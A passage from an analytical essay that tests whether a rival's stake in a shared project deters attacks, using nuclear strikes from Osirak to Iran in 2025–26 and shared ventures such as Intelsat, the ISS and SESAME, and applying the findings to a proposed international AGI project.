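The prospect of retaliation did not deter states from attacking, and fear of international condemnation did not seem to either. This counts against the claim about stakes, because a stake, like these threats, works partly by making an attack worse for the attacker.

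But there have been too few attacks for a statistical test to rule out that fear of the consequences deters states from attacking. Fuhrmann's survey describes governments that did hold back for this reason. In the 1980s India dropped plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation, and the United States refrained from bombing North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences.

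Even the result for past violence is imprecise. The estimated effect is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so the true value could plausibly be from about 0.9 to 4.8. Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data in 2020 and got the same estimate, according to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the result holds under different assumptions.

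In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran less likely than the media implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a direct war with it. Israel did bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but this fits their theory because the two countries had fired missiles at each other's territory the year before.

The study's three factors don't include foreign ownership or staff, so evidence about those has to come from individual cases. Outside the Iran–Iraq war, the attacker in these cases was usually a stronger state trying to stop a weaker one from catching up, whereas in most AI scenarios a weaker rival attacks the leader. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence about attacks by a state guarding a monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider most likely, than about attacks by a weaker rival.

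### The American debate about China, 1963–64

China began its nuclear programme with the Soviet Union as a partner. The Soviets helped plan a plutonium complex and promised a sample bomb, but the arrangement began to break down in June 1959, before they had delivered the bomb or any key parts for the complex. When American officials later considered attacking the programme, they hoped the Soviets would help them.

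*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000), a history based on declassified documents, includes a colleague's recollection that President Kennedy wondered aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear facilities, or whether the Soviet Union might do it. In May 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, tried to discuss China with the Soviet ambassador, who was not interested. Further approaches that year and the next also failed.

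Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, weakened the case for attacking China's nuclear programme. He argued in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could reach China with nuclear weapons but China could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he compared open air raids with covert sabotage. He thought an attack would delay the programme by only four or five years and might miss sites that American intelligence had not found. He also thought China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

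Johnson thought an attack would be more acceptable to world opinion if most countries signed arms control treaties and China openly flouted them, because the United States could then present the attack as enforcement. In 1949, George Eliot had proposed using the Baruch Plan in a similar way.

On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's main advisers opposed an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear programme by the United States alone, but they still saw possibilities for joint action with Moscow, according to Burr and Richelson's document collection, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001). China tested its first nuclear bomb a month later.

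The Soviet refusal helped to protect China, because the United States would have had to act alone. But Moscow no longer had a stake in the programme. Burr and Richelson suggest that the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, refused because he wanted to repair relations with Beijing and feared that the talks would leak. In August 1969, during fighting on the Chinese border, Moscow itself threatened China's nuclear sites, even though it had helped to start the programme. It is unclear whether it meant to attack.

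### Osirak, 1981

Osirak was a research reactor near Baghdad that France supplied to Iraq for peaceful purposes. It was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for weapons anyway, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

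An earlier attack took place in France itself. In April 1979, saboteurs near Toulon blew up parts of the reactor that were awaiting shipment to Iraq. Many people suspect Israel, which has never admitted responsibility.

The presence of foreign staff affected the timing of Israel's raid, but only slightly. In a statement the next day, the Israeli government said it had chosen a Sunday because it expected the 100 to 150 foreign experts to be off work. Concern for them could have shifted the raid by a few days. Fear of fallout mattered more because it gave Israel a deadline. According to the statement, the reactor was likely to start in July or September, after which bombing it could spread radiation over Baghdad.

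The safeguards didn't reassure Israel either. Fuhrmann thinks that states with a history of conflict tend to assume the worst about each other, whatever the inspectors find. The head of the IAEA complained that Israel had also attacked "the Agency's safeguards".

Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor tests whether an attacker will spare a project to avoid harming another country's people and property. It is not a fair test of whether having a stake in a project deters a state from attacking it, because Israel owned no part of the reactor, received nothing from it and lost nothing when it was destroyed. The protection a foreign partner provides depends on how much the attacker cares about that partner's reaction, and Israel had little to fear from France. The raid even helped Israel by leading France to refuse further aid to Iraq's nuclear programme.

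Other partners gave no better protection. Iraq first bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr, a West German project, in March 1984 and attacked it several more times. A 1987 raid killed a West German nuclear official. North Korea was helping Syria build the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Neither attacker had a stake in the project it bombed.

### Iran's share in a French plant

In the mid-1970s the Shah's government in Iran lent about $1 billion towards a large uranium enrichment plant in southern France. The plant belonged to Eurodif, a company founded by France and several other European countries. Through a joint holding company with France, Iran also acquired an indirect share of about 10 per cent in Eurodif and the right to buy about the same share of the plant's output.

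The arrangement broke down after the 1979 revolution. Iran's new government at first abandoned most of the Shah's nuclear plans and stopped its payments, then demanded its money back. Later it asked for enriched uranium, which France refused to supply. The two governments settled the financial dispute in 1991, when France agreed to repay the loan with interest, about $1.6 billion in all. Iran kept its indirect share but never received enriched uranium.

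Both sides had broken commitments, but Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif as proof that Iran can't rely on foreigners for fuel. The episode shows that a stake may be of little use to a state that falls out with the host, since Iran could neither seize equipment nor make the plant deliver. It isn't evidence about whether a stake prevents attacks, because Iran had no reason to bomb a plant in France.

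### The consortium talks of 2025

In spring 2025 Iran and the United States discussed a new enrichment consortium. Oman mediated the talks, which began on 12 April. Both sides wanted some limit on Iran's programme, and a shared plant seemed to offer a compromise between unrestricted Iranian enrichment and none.

Press reports described two versions of the idea. In Iran's version, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would help to fund a plant in Iran and would have access to it, and American companies might also invest. The American version, which Oman's foreign minister took to Tehran on 31 May, would have included the United States, Saudi Arabia and other Arab states. It might have allowed Iran some low-level enrichment at first but would eventually have required it to stop enriching on its own soil. Israel was not part of either version, and neither Gulf state had publicly committed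 to joining.

Public statements by the people in charge show that they disagreed mainly about where enrichment would happen:

- On 18 May the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, told ABC News that the United States could not accept even 1 per cent of an enrichment capability in Iran.
- On 23 May Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote on X that a deal was possible if the aim was zero nuclear weapons, but not if it was zero enrichment.
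- On 2 June President Trump wrote that the agreement would not allow any enrichment of uranium.
- On 4 June Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American proposal. He argued that even a hundred nuclear power stations would be useless without enrichment, because Iran would have to ask the United States for fuel.

Some of this was probably bargaining, and the reported American offer was more flexible than Trump's post. But Khamenei argued that Iran could not trust a foreign supplier, which he expected to attach conditions later, as Iranians believed France had done. A plant in Iran would have solved that problem, because Iran could have kept running it if the partners broke their promises. The United States saw the plant as dangerous for the same reason. The planners of 1946 had faced the same difficulty when they proposed putting atomic plants in each country.

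The talks had not formally ended when Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before the next round was due. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, justified the attack by saying that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had begun taking steps to turn it into weapons.

Even a successful deal would have given Israel, the first attacker, no stake in the plant. Israel would have had to rely on American, Saudi and Emirati involvement to keep the plant peaceful. It might still have hesitated to bomb a site with American investors and engineers, since it depends on American weapons and diplomatic support. The American presence would have been much stronger third-party protection than France gave Osirak, but it was never tested.

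### The attacks on Iran since June 2025

Israel struck Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, the nuclear complex at Isfahan and many other targets, and killed nuclear scientists. On 22 June 2025, American aircraft and missiles hit Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. American officials estimated that the strikes had set the programme back around two years, while a leaked assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months.

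A larger war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched new strikes across Iran. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that key nuclear sites were badly damaged, but that Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent to make up to ten bombs after further processing. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reported that attention then turned to Pickaxe Mountain, another nuclear site, which Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike.

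In mid-November the IAEA still could not verify what was in an underground plant at Isfahan, and it was unclear what had happened to about 441 kilograms of enriched uranium. *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (International Business Times, 2026) also reported that Trump saw no need for a nuclear deal and that Iranian officials refused to send the uranium abroad.

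The attacks have therefore left outsiders knowing less about the programme. By the logic of Debs and Monteiro's model, this makes another attack more likely, because the attackers can't be sure that the danger is gone. The lack of information also makes a new consortium harder to arrange, because Iran would have to show its partners what it still has, and doing so could help the United States and Israel choose their next targets.

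### Why was Bushehr different?

Russia finished the power plant that West Germany had begun at Bushehr, and the reactor started supplying electricity in 2011. Russian specialists help run it and are building more reactors next to it. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites, which had no foreign staff, but did not bomb Bushehr. An Israeli military spokesman said Israel had struck the plant, but another official soon called the statement a mistake.

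Direct evidence suggests that Russian workers helped protect the Bushehr nuclear plant. During the June war, President Putin said that more than 200 Russians were working there and that Israel's leaders had agreed to ensure their safety. If so, the workers' presence gave Russia a reason to ask for that assurance and Israel a reason to be careful around the plant.

But there were other good reasons to spare the plant. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi warned the UN Security Council on 20 June that a direct hit could release a large amount of radioactivity. Arab states across the Gulf, some of them close American partners, take much of their drinking water from the sea. The plant is also of limited use for making a bomb, because Russia supplies its fuel and Iran has agreed to return the spent fuel.

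A comparison with other reactors helps to separate these explanations, although it doesn't settle the matter:

| Site | Foreign involvement at the time | Working reactor? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | French staff | No, start-up was near | Israel destroyed it |
| Bushehr, 1984–88 | West German project | No, unfinished | Iraq damaged it several times |
| Syrian reactor, 2007 | North Korean help | No, unfinished | Israel destroyed it |
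| Arak, Iran, June 2025 | No resident foreign staff | No, and no fuel | Israel bombed it |
| Bushehr, June 2025 | Russian staff | Yes | No confirmed strike |

Foreign involvement did not save the first three reactors in the table, none of which was running. Bushehr is the most useful comparison, because Iraq bombed it when it had foreign partners but no nuclear fuel, and Israel spared it when it had both. This suggests that the risk of fallout mattered more than the presence of foreign staff. But the attackers were different, and Israel had more reason to avoid angering Russia than Iraq had to worry about West Germany. A working power reactor in Iran with no foreign staff would be a better test, but none exists.

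Having nuclear fuel at a site doesn't always keep armies away either. Russian forces occupied nuclear facilities in Ukraine after the 2022 invasion, which prompted Dolzikova's study of why states use force against such sites, *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack* (2025). But Russia wanted to hold the large power plant at Zaporizhzhia, and a state that wants to use a plant has a reason not to destroy it.

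Foreign staff also tend to work at sites of low military value. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Russian specialists worked at Fordow on a project to make isotopes for medicine and industry. Russia suspended the work in December 2019, after Iran resumed enriching uranium there. By the time the United States bombed Fordow, the site had become more threatening and had lost its foreign partner. Simply comparing sites with and without foreign staff will therefore exaggerate how much protection the staff give.

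The war of 2026 tested the Russian presence more severely. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, evacuated most of its staff from Bushehr. In June it refused to resume work until it was sure they would be safe, according to the newspaper Vedomosti. In October its head, Alexei Likhachev, told the broadcaster Vesti that 20 had stayed even during the worst days and that 135 were now back. In November RT, a Russian state outlet, quoted him as saying the project had withstood the test of military strikes.

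The plant's survival is consistent with either explanation. Russia had too few people there to stop the fighting around them, but even 20 Russians could have made an attacker hesitate to hit the reactor. Russia plainly could not protect the rest of the Iranian programme in the same way. A foreign partner at one site may just lead an attacker to hit other sites instead.

### Reactors for North Korea

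The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) is the closest that potential attackers have come to investing in a nuclear programme they feared. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon, which could produce plutonium for weapons. William Perry, then secretary of defense, later wrote that the government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

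Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its work at Yongbyon. In return it would get two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bombs, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in 1995 to carry out the deal, and the European Union joined its board two years later. South Korea agreed to pay about 70 per cent of the reactors' cost.

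South Korean engineers and labourers lived at the construction site in Kumho, on North Korea's east coast, although the two countries were still technically at war. The project survived several crises. South Korea suspended cooperation in 1996 after a North Korean submarine carrying commandos ran aground on the South Korean coast, but it resumed work when North Korea expressed regret.

KEDO gave both Koreas something to lose. North Korea would lose the oil and the reactors if it restarted Yongbyon. South Korea had money and citizens inside the North, so it would have lost more in a war. But the plant at risk of attack was Yongbyon, while the new reactors and the South Korean workers were at Kumho. An American attack on Yongbyon would have left the half-built reactors standing, and it would have harmed the workers only if North Korea had retaliated against them.

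The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. KEDO stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted Yongbyon. The last workers left Kumho in January 2006, with the reactors about a third complete. KEDO formally ended the project in May, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October.

The Agreed Framework probably reduced the danger of an attack in 1994, because it froze the activity that the United States had been ready to fight over. That makes it more like the payments in Spaniel's model than like a share in a continuing project. It is hard to see any later effect from KEDO, since the United States didn't attack while the organisation existed or after the project collapsed. North Korea could have devastated Seoul with artillery throughout, which may be enough to explain why there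 was no attack in either period.

### India and Pakistan promise not to attack

The leaders of India and Pakistan agreed informally in December 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, with no shared project involved. India had considered striking Kahuta in 1982 and 1984, and Pakistan had considered striking Indian nuclear sites in 1984. According to Fuhrmann, India considered striking Kahuta again in 1986–87, after the agreement.

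India and Pakistan signed an agreement on 31 December 1988, which took effect in January 1991. Each promises not to destroy or damage the other's reactors, enrichment plants and other nuclear installations, or help anyone else do so. Every year on 1 January they exchange lists of the sites and their locations. Wallace warned in 1946 that inspections could expose Soviet sites in a similar way, but India and Pakistan disclose theirs to each other at the same time.

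The agreement faced a serious test in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two sides fought for four days. India hit several Pakistani air bases, and rumours spread that it had also struck a nuclear site in the Kirana Hills, near one of them. An Indian air force commander denied this on 12 May, and the IAEA reported no release of radiation from any Pakistani nuclear facility. There is no confirmed case of either country striking a nuclear installation.

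India and Pakistan also continued to exchange lists after the fighting. They did so as usual on 1 January 2026, even though India had suspended its part in the Indus river-sharing treaty, which brings Pakistan large and obvious benefits.

Neither India nor Pakistan gets money, electricity or votes from the other's nuclear programme. Their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations seems to last because an attack could bring a similar attack in return, fallout near the attacker's own border and possibly nuclear war. Both countries had or nearly had the bomb by 1988, so this fear might have protected the installations without any agreement. The lists of installations they exchange each year may still help by making clear which sites are off limits. That is useful in a war where missiles land close to those sites, but it wouldn't restrain a state that had decided to destroy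 its rival's programme.

### Who held the stake?

The cases give little direct evidence on the claim, because the state that might attack has almost never held the stake:

| Who held a stake | Cases | Was there an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The potential attacker | United States and South Korea in KEDO, at a different site from the one they feared | No, but also none after KEDO ended |
| The target | North Korea in KEDO; Iran in Eurodif | None on North Korea; attacks on Iran decades after the Eurodif dispute |
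| A third party | France at Osirak; West Germany and later Russia at Bushehr; North Korea in Syria | Yes, except at the working reactor in Bushehr |
| Nobody outside the country | China in 1963–64; Natanz and Fordow in 2025; India and Pakistan | On Iran only |

Third-party stakes have the worst record of preventing attacks. They failed to protect three unfinished reactors, and their one success, at Bushehr, may be due to the risk of fallout in neighbouring countries and the plant's low military value. This is evidence against the hope that foreign investors or engineers from neutral countries would protect an AI data centre. Bombing a data centre also would not carry the risk of fallout that may have protected Bushehr.

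Giving a state that might be attacked a stake in an international project is meant to make its nuclear programme less frightening, so that no other state wants to attack it. This can work while the state accepts limits in return, as North Korea did for several years. Eurodif gave Iran a share in enrichment abroad, but after a dispute with France, Iran built its own enrichment plants, which became the targets.

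The claim about AI depends on the first row, where KEDO is the only example and a poor one. A proper test would need a state that wanted to destroy a plant and also owned part of it. The American version of the 2025 consortium might have come close, because the United States would have been both a potential attacker and a partner, but Israel would still have been outside the consortium.

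## Have shared industries, satellites and laboratories kept rivals at peace?

In the nuclear cases, hardly any state both wanted to destroy a project and owned part of it. Rivals have shared other kinds of projects since 1945, including heavy industry, a space station and an X-ray laboratory. Such a project is a good test of whether inclusive institutions make attacks less likely only if its members were rivals at the time and it had enough military value to frighten a state and give it a reason to attack.

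### Coal and steel

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed to put French and West German coal and steel production under a single authority. Jean Monnet, who ran France's economic planning, had inspired the idea. Both countries needed coal and steel to make weapons, and Schuman argued that producing coal and steel jointly would make a war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them, and the six countries signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951.

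Schuman wanted a High Authority "whose decisions will bind France, Germany and other member countries" (text reprinted by the Robert Schuman Foundation). Its nine members decided by majority and were not allowed to take instructions from their governments. The Authority collected a levy on coal and steel production, lent money for modernisation and could fine companies that broke the rules. Companies had to tell it about large investments in advance, so a sudden expansion of steelmaking for weapons would have been hard to hide.

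The High Authority needed national ministers to approve its most drastic measures, such as production quotas in a crisis. When it asked for emergency powers during a coal glut in 1959, the ministers refused. War also remained materially possible, because the Community left every mine and steelworks where it was, and a government that wanted a war could have seized the plants on its own soil and run them alone.

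France had good reason to worry about German industry. The two countries had fought three wars in eighty years, and in 1923 French and Belgian troops had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, to extract reparations. After 1945 the Allies limited German steel output, but the United States wanted West Germany to recover. Days before the declaration, Monnet warned in a memorandum that Germany had asked to raise its output from 11 to 14 million tonnes. He predicted that France would refuse, the Americans would insist, and France would give in.

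France's position resembled that of the rival in the worked example, which expects to lose its bargaining power. France gave up controls it was about to lose anyway and got lasting influence over German industry in return. West Germany got equal treatment and an end to the Allied limits. The deal probably removed a source of conflict, but other forces made war very unlikely in the 1950s.

Germany's defeat was the most immediate reason for peace between France and West Germany. West Germany had no army until 1955 and had American, British and French troops on its territory, so it couldn't have attacked France. France had little reason to attack a country it was helping to occupy. The Soviet threat also gave both countries a more dangerous enemy, which would have gained greatly from a war between them. American protection mattered for longer. France could let German industry grow without relying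 only on German promises, because American troops would stay in Germany and the United States had promised in 1949 to defend France.

Two comparisons suggest that these forces mattered more than the Community did. Britain did not join until 1973, yet it was as much at peace with West Germany as France was. And in 1926, steelmakers from Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg had formed a cartel that set production quotas and fined members for exceeding them. Many people hoped it would reconcile France and Germany, but a version of it was still operating when the two countries went to war in 1939. The comparison is imperfect because the cartel was private, with no public authority over it, but it shows that dividing up an industry does not by itself prevent war.

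American protection wasn't always enough either. Greece and Turkey were both members of NATO, the American-led alliance, when they came close to war over Cyprus in 1974. The Community may have helped France and West Germany avoid that kind of quarrel, especially in later decades when Germany was strong again. The bigger problem with applying this precedent to an AI project shared by the United States and China is that no stronger country could protect both.

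### The satellite network that the Soviet Union didn't join

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's shared AI project, began as an arrangement among allies. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed to jointly own a worldwide network of communications satellites. Members put in capital and paid for the satellite service they used. In return they got a share of the profits and free access to the project's inventions and technical data. An American company, COMSAT, managed the network.

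Votes depended on each country's expected use, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The American share started at 60.1 per cent, according to Forethought. It would fall as other countries joined, but later members together could never hold more than 17 per cent, which kept the American share above half. Important decisions needed the United States plus another 12.5 per cent, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

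The United States accepted these favourable terms as temporary and promised to renegotiate. New agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, began to take management away from COMSAT and made it easier for countries to set up separate regional systems. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

The network was open to all states, but the Soviet Union had little to gain by joining. Most of its long-distance communications were domestic, and as a latecomer it would have had to share the 17 per cent with every other new member. An American company also ran the organisation. The United States wasn't eager for the Soviet Union to join either. American officials kept the negotiations out of the United Nations partly because they feared that the Soviet Union would drag them out, and one of their aims for the network was to win over developing countries before the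 Soviet Union did. In 1971 the Soviet Union launched a competing organisation, Intersputnik, which stayed small.

The Soviet Union, the main rival, therefore had almost no stake in Intelsat, but it still didn't attack the satellites. It had little reason to. Intelsat had some military value, because the Pentagon planned to use the civilian network for everything except classified messages, but losing a few telephone satellites would not have changed the balance of power. The Soviet Union also lacked the means, because the anti-satellite weapons it tested from the late 1960s could reach only low orbits, and Intelsat's satellites were about 36,000 kilometres up.

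American spy satellites flew much lower and had far more military value. The Soviet Union didn't destroy those either, even though no rival held a share in them. In 1972 the two governments promised not to interfere with the satellites that each used to check the other's compliance with arms limits. Each side needed its own satellites and could have retaliated against the other's, which seems enough to explain their restraint.

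The Soviet Union did gain one small reason not to attack Intelsat. In 1971 it agreed with the United States to move the emergency "hot line" between their leaders onto satellites, with one circuit through Intelsat and another through a Soviet system. An attack on either network would have damaged a line that both leaders might need in a crisis. But the hot line started working over satellites only in 1978, and by then Intelsat had gone more than a decade without an attack.

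### Two halves of a space station

The International Space Station is a much closer partnership between rivals. The United States and Russia began assembling it with other partners in 1998, when relations were good, and they built it so that neither country could easily run it alone. The American segment supplies most of the electricity, while the Russian segment provides the propulsion that keeps the station in orbit and moves it away from debris.

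The crews depend on each other too. NASA says its astronauts and Russia's cosmonauts are not trained to operate each other's segments of the station without help on board. If something fails on the Russian side, only the cosmonauts can fully deal with it. Universe Today's *Wondering how Dependant ISS is on Russia?* reproduces a list in which NASA explains that so many cables, pipes and software links join the two segments that separating them would be dangerous.

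Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 strained its cooperation with the United States on the International Space Station. NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but made an exception for the station. It needed Russia to keep sending people there, because the United States had retired its space shuttles in 2011 and was buying seats on Russian spacecraft. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister, mocked this dependence by suggesting that the Americans use a trampoline. The Pentagon also relied on Russian-built engines for the rocket that launched many of its reconnaissance satellites, according to DW's *Russia's role in space*.

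The invasion of Ukraine in 2022 damaged relations far more, yet the International Space Station kept working. That May, WNYC's *Russia's war in Ukraine is threatening an outpost of cooperation in space* (2022) contrasted the two presidents' insults with the routine in orbit, where the crews lived side by side and talked to mission controllers in both countries. Some people expected this cooperation to end soon. Scott Kelly, a former astronaut who had spent nearly a year on board with Russian colleagues, told Michigan Public (2022) that NASA should prepare for Russia to leave. In July the new head of Roscosmos announced that Russia would leave after 2024.

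Russia stayed in the International Space Station partnership. In August 2025 NASA and Roscosmos planned to run the station until 2028, and in July 2026 they extended this to 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, travelled to the Russian launch site at Baikonur, where the two sides also discussed common technical standards for their future stations. Zvezda's *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года* (2026) reported that they signed nothing. The agencies have also disagreed about air leaks on the ageing station. In October the head of Roscosmos said that, at American request, they would also keep flying each other's crew members until 2030 (Govorit Moskva's *В «Роскосмосе» сообщили о продлении перекрёстных полётов на МКС до 2030 года*).

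Mutual dependence explains well why neither the United States nor Russia left the International Space Station. Either could have stranded the other, but it would have lost its own half of the station too. Russia also had nowhere else to send its cosmonauts. But leaving is different from attacking, and nobody had a reason to attack a laboratory for experiments in weightlessness. It didn't threaten Russia, and destroying it would not have weakened the American armed forces.

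Russia did endanger the station once, as a side effect of a weapons test. On 15 November 2021 it fired a missile at one of its own dead satellites, orbiting slightly above the station, and created more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The four Americans, two Russians and one German on board had to shelter in their docked spacecraft in case a fragment hit. In June 2022 a Russian cargo ship fired its engines to move the station out of the path of a piece of the same satellite. Pyotr Dubrov, one of the two cosmonauts who took shelter, returned to the station in July 2026, a few hours before Roscosmos announced the extension to 2030.

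Russia had a large stake in the station by the standards of any proposed AI project, including equipment and staff on board and an effective veto over whether it kept flying. Russia still didn't call off the test or choose a target in a lower orbit, where the debris would have been less dangerous to the crew. The risk to the station was small, and Russia probably expected to avoid serious consequences. But the defence ministry ran the test, while the space agency had the most to lose from an accident. A stake may do little to restrain a state if the people who benefit from it don't control the state's weapons.

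### Iran and Israel in one laboratory

SESAME, near Amman in Jordan, is a synchrotron, a machine that sends electrons round a ring to produce intense X-rays. Scientists use the X-rays to study materials such as battery components, proteins and ancient manuscripts. Its members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey, several of which have no diplomatic relations with each other.

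SESAME's organisers got around that problem by having each government send its membership papers to UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, instead of signing an agreement with the others. In *From dreams to beams*, Rabinovici (2023), an Israeli physicist and one of the founders, recalls that his group borrowed this idea, among others, from CERN. He thinks SESAME had a harder task, because CERN's members had finished their war and knew who had won. CERN took less than ten years to set up, compared with about 25 for SESAME.

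The members' financial stakes in the laboratory are small. In 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each pledged $5 million towards building the machine. Iran hasn't paid, which it blames on sanctions. The whole laboratory ran on about $5.3 million in 2022. Even so, scientists submit around 150 proposals for experiments every six months, according to *SESAME* (Lausi, Gillies and Heuer, 2025), which also notes that Pakistan is inclined to leave.

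Two Iranian physicists who represented their country at SESAME were murdered in Tehran in 2010. A remote-controlled bomb on a motorcycle killed Masoud Ali-Mohammadi in January, and Majid Shahriari died in another attack in November. Brumfiel's *Synchrotron project weathers Middle-East storm* reported that SESAME's members, including Israelis, held a minute's silence for Ali-Mohammadi. Iran blamed Israel and later executed a man it accused of killing Ali-Mohammadi for Israeli intelligence. Israel has never acknowledged either killing.

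The physicists were much more likely killed for their nuclear connections than for their work on the synchrotron. The head of Iran's atomic energy agency confirmed that Shahriari had worked on one of its "great projects", according to Physics World. Ali-Mohammadi's case is less clear. His research didn't appear to concern weapons, but he had ties to institutions at the centre of the nuclear programme, as Physics Today's *Who killed an Iranian physicist?* (2010) noted. Taking part in a shared project didn't protect the two men from somebody who wanted to stop a different one. If Israel was responsible, it killed two delegates to a laboratory of which it was a founding member.

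The wars of 2025 and 2026 were a harsher test for science in the region. *Academic assassinations are a threat to global science* (Qaiumzadeh, 2025) reports that Israeli air strikes in June 2025 killed at least 14 Iranian scientists, engineers and their relatives. Israel's Weizmann Institute and Ben Gurion University were hit in the same war. *Researchers express 'grave concern' over attacks on Iranian institutions and science* (Banks, 2026) reports that, in the war that began in February 2026, American and Israeli attacks damaged Isfahan University of Technology, Sharif University of Technology and other Iranian institutions.

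SESAME seems to have escaped damage in both wars, though the fighting made it harder to reach. Jordan closed its airspace when Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 (AFP's *Jordan, Iraq close airspace after Israel strikes Iran* (2025)). On 22 July 2026 Jordan's air defences detected six missiles from Iran, according to The Jordan Times (2026), and the European Union's aviation agency asked airlines to stay out of Jordanian airspace (L'Orient Today's *EU aviation agency adds Jordan to no-fly warning list as fighting continues* (2026)). SESAME relies on visiting researchers, some of whom must have stayed away.

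SESAME continued to operate. Delegates to its council met in Grenoble, France, in May 2026, with Iran and Israel both still members (ESRF (2026)). SESAME then invited scientists to apply by 22 September for time on its synchrotron in the first half of 2027.

Missiles and bombs hit national laboratories in Iran and Israel but not SESAME, the laboratory that both countries belong to. This is weak evidence that shared ownership protected SESAME, because it is in Jordan, which neither country was trying to defeat. SESAME also has no known military use, whereas the European Union has long had sanctions on Sharif University over its alleged links to Iran's weapons programmes. A fairer comparison would be with a purely Jordanian laboratory of the same kind, and nobody attacked Jordan's universities either.

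### Sparing the project and preventing the war

The four projects had very different members, but none of them combined a serious rivalry with high military value:

| Project | Were the members rivals at the time? | Did it have military value? | Did anyone have reason to attack it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and Steel Community | Recent enemies, by then on the same side | High | Little, with Allied troops in West Germany |
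| Intelsat | Mostly allies, with the main rival outside | Some | Little |
| International Space Station | Yes, especially after 2014 | Very little | No |
| SESAME | Yes, and two were at war in 2025 and 2026 | None known | No |

The way governments choose their partners probably explains this pattern. They share militarily important industries with states they already trust, and harmless science with states they don't. This creates a selection effect, in which sharing appears to protect projects that would mostly be safe anyway. An AGI project that included both the United States and China would share militarily important technology between states that distrust each other, a dangerous combination that none of these cases covers.

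The table also covers only attacks on the project itself, not wars between its members. Iran and Israel have fought each other twice while belonging to the same laboratory. Cooperation on the space station continued after Russia invaded Ukraine, but it didn't prevent the invasion. The United States and Russia haven't fought each other directly while sharing the station, but both have nuclear weapons, and they had already avoided a direct war for decades before they shared one.

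Schuman wanted joint production to rule out any war between France and Germany, and he cared about the steelworks mainly as a means to that end. The claim about AI is more modest because it requires only that a rival leave one project alone, which it might do even while hostile to the leading state in other ways.

A shared project can still be destroyed in a war about something else. In a war over Taiwan, China might bomb an American data centre because the American armed forces were using it, even if China owned part of the company and had never wanted to stop its research. Suppose, for illustration, that each year a rival has a 2 per cent chance of attacking an AI project to stop it and a 3 per cent chance of destroying it in a war over another dispute. If giving the rival a stake in the project halved the first risk, the total would fall from 5 per cent to 4. Putting the project in a neutral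 country might reduce the second risk, though Iranian missiles crossed Jordan's airspace despite its neutrality.

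## Do states that share international organisations fight less?

Four shared projects are too few to show whether sharing prevents attacks. Political scientists have looked for a wider pattern in records covering most of the world's states and going back to 1885. They disagree about whether states that belong to the same international organisations are less likely to fight each other.

### Thousands of pairs of states

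Most of these studies use the same basic design. Researchers list pairs of states year by year, so India and Pakistan in 1965 is one observation and the same pair in 1966 is another. For each observation, they count the organisations both states belong to and note whether the two had a militarised dispute. They then estimate how the chance of a dispute changes with the number of shared organisations, holding other causes of conflict constant.

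*The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (Russett, Oneal and Davis, 1998) applied this design to the years 1950 to 1985. The tripod's legs are representative government, trade and international law, which Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 would together bring lasting peace. The study has 19,752 observations of pairs of states with a realistic chance of fighting, which means neighbours and pairs that included Britain, China, France, the Soviet Union or the United States.

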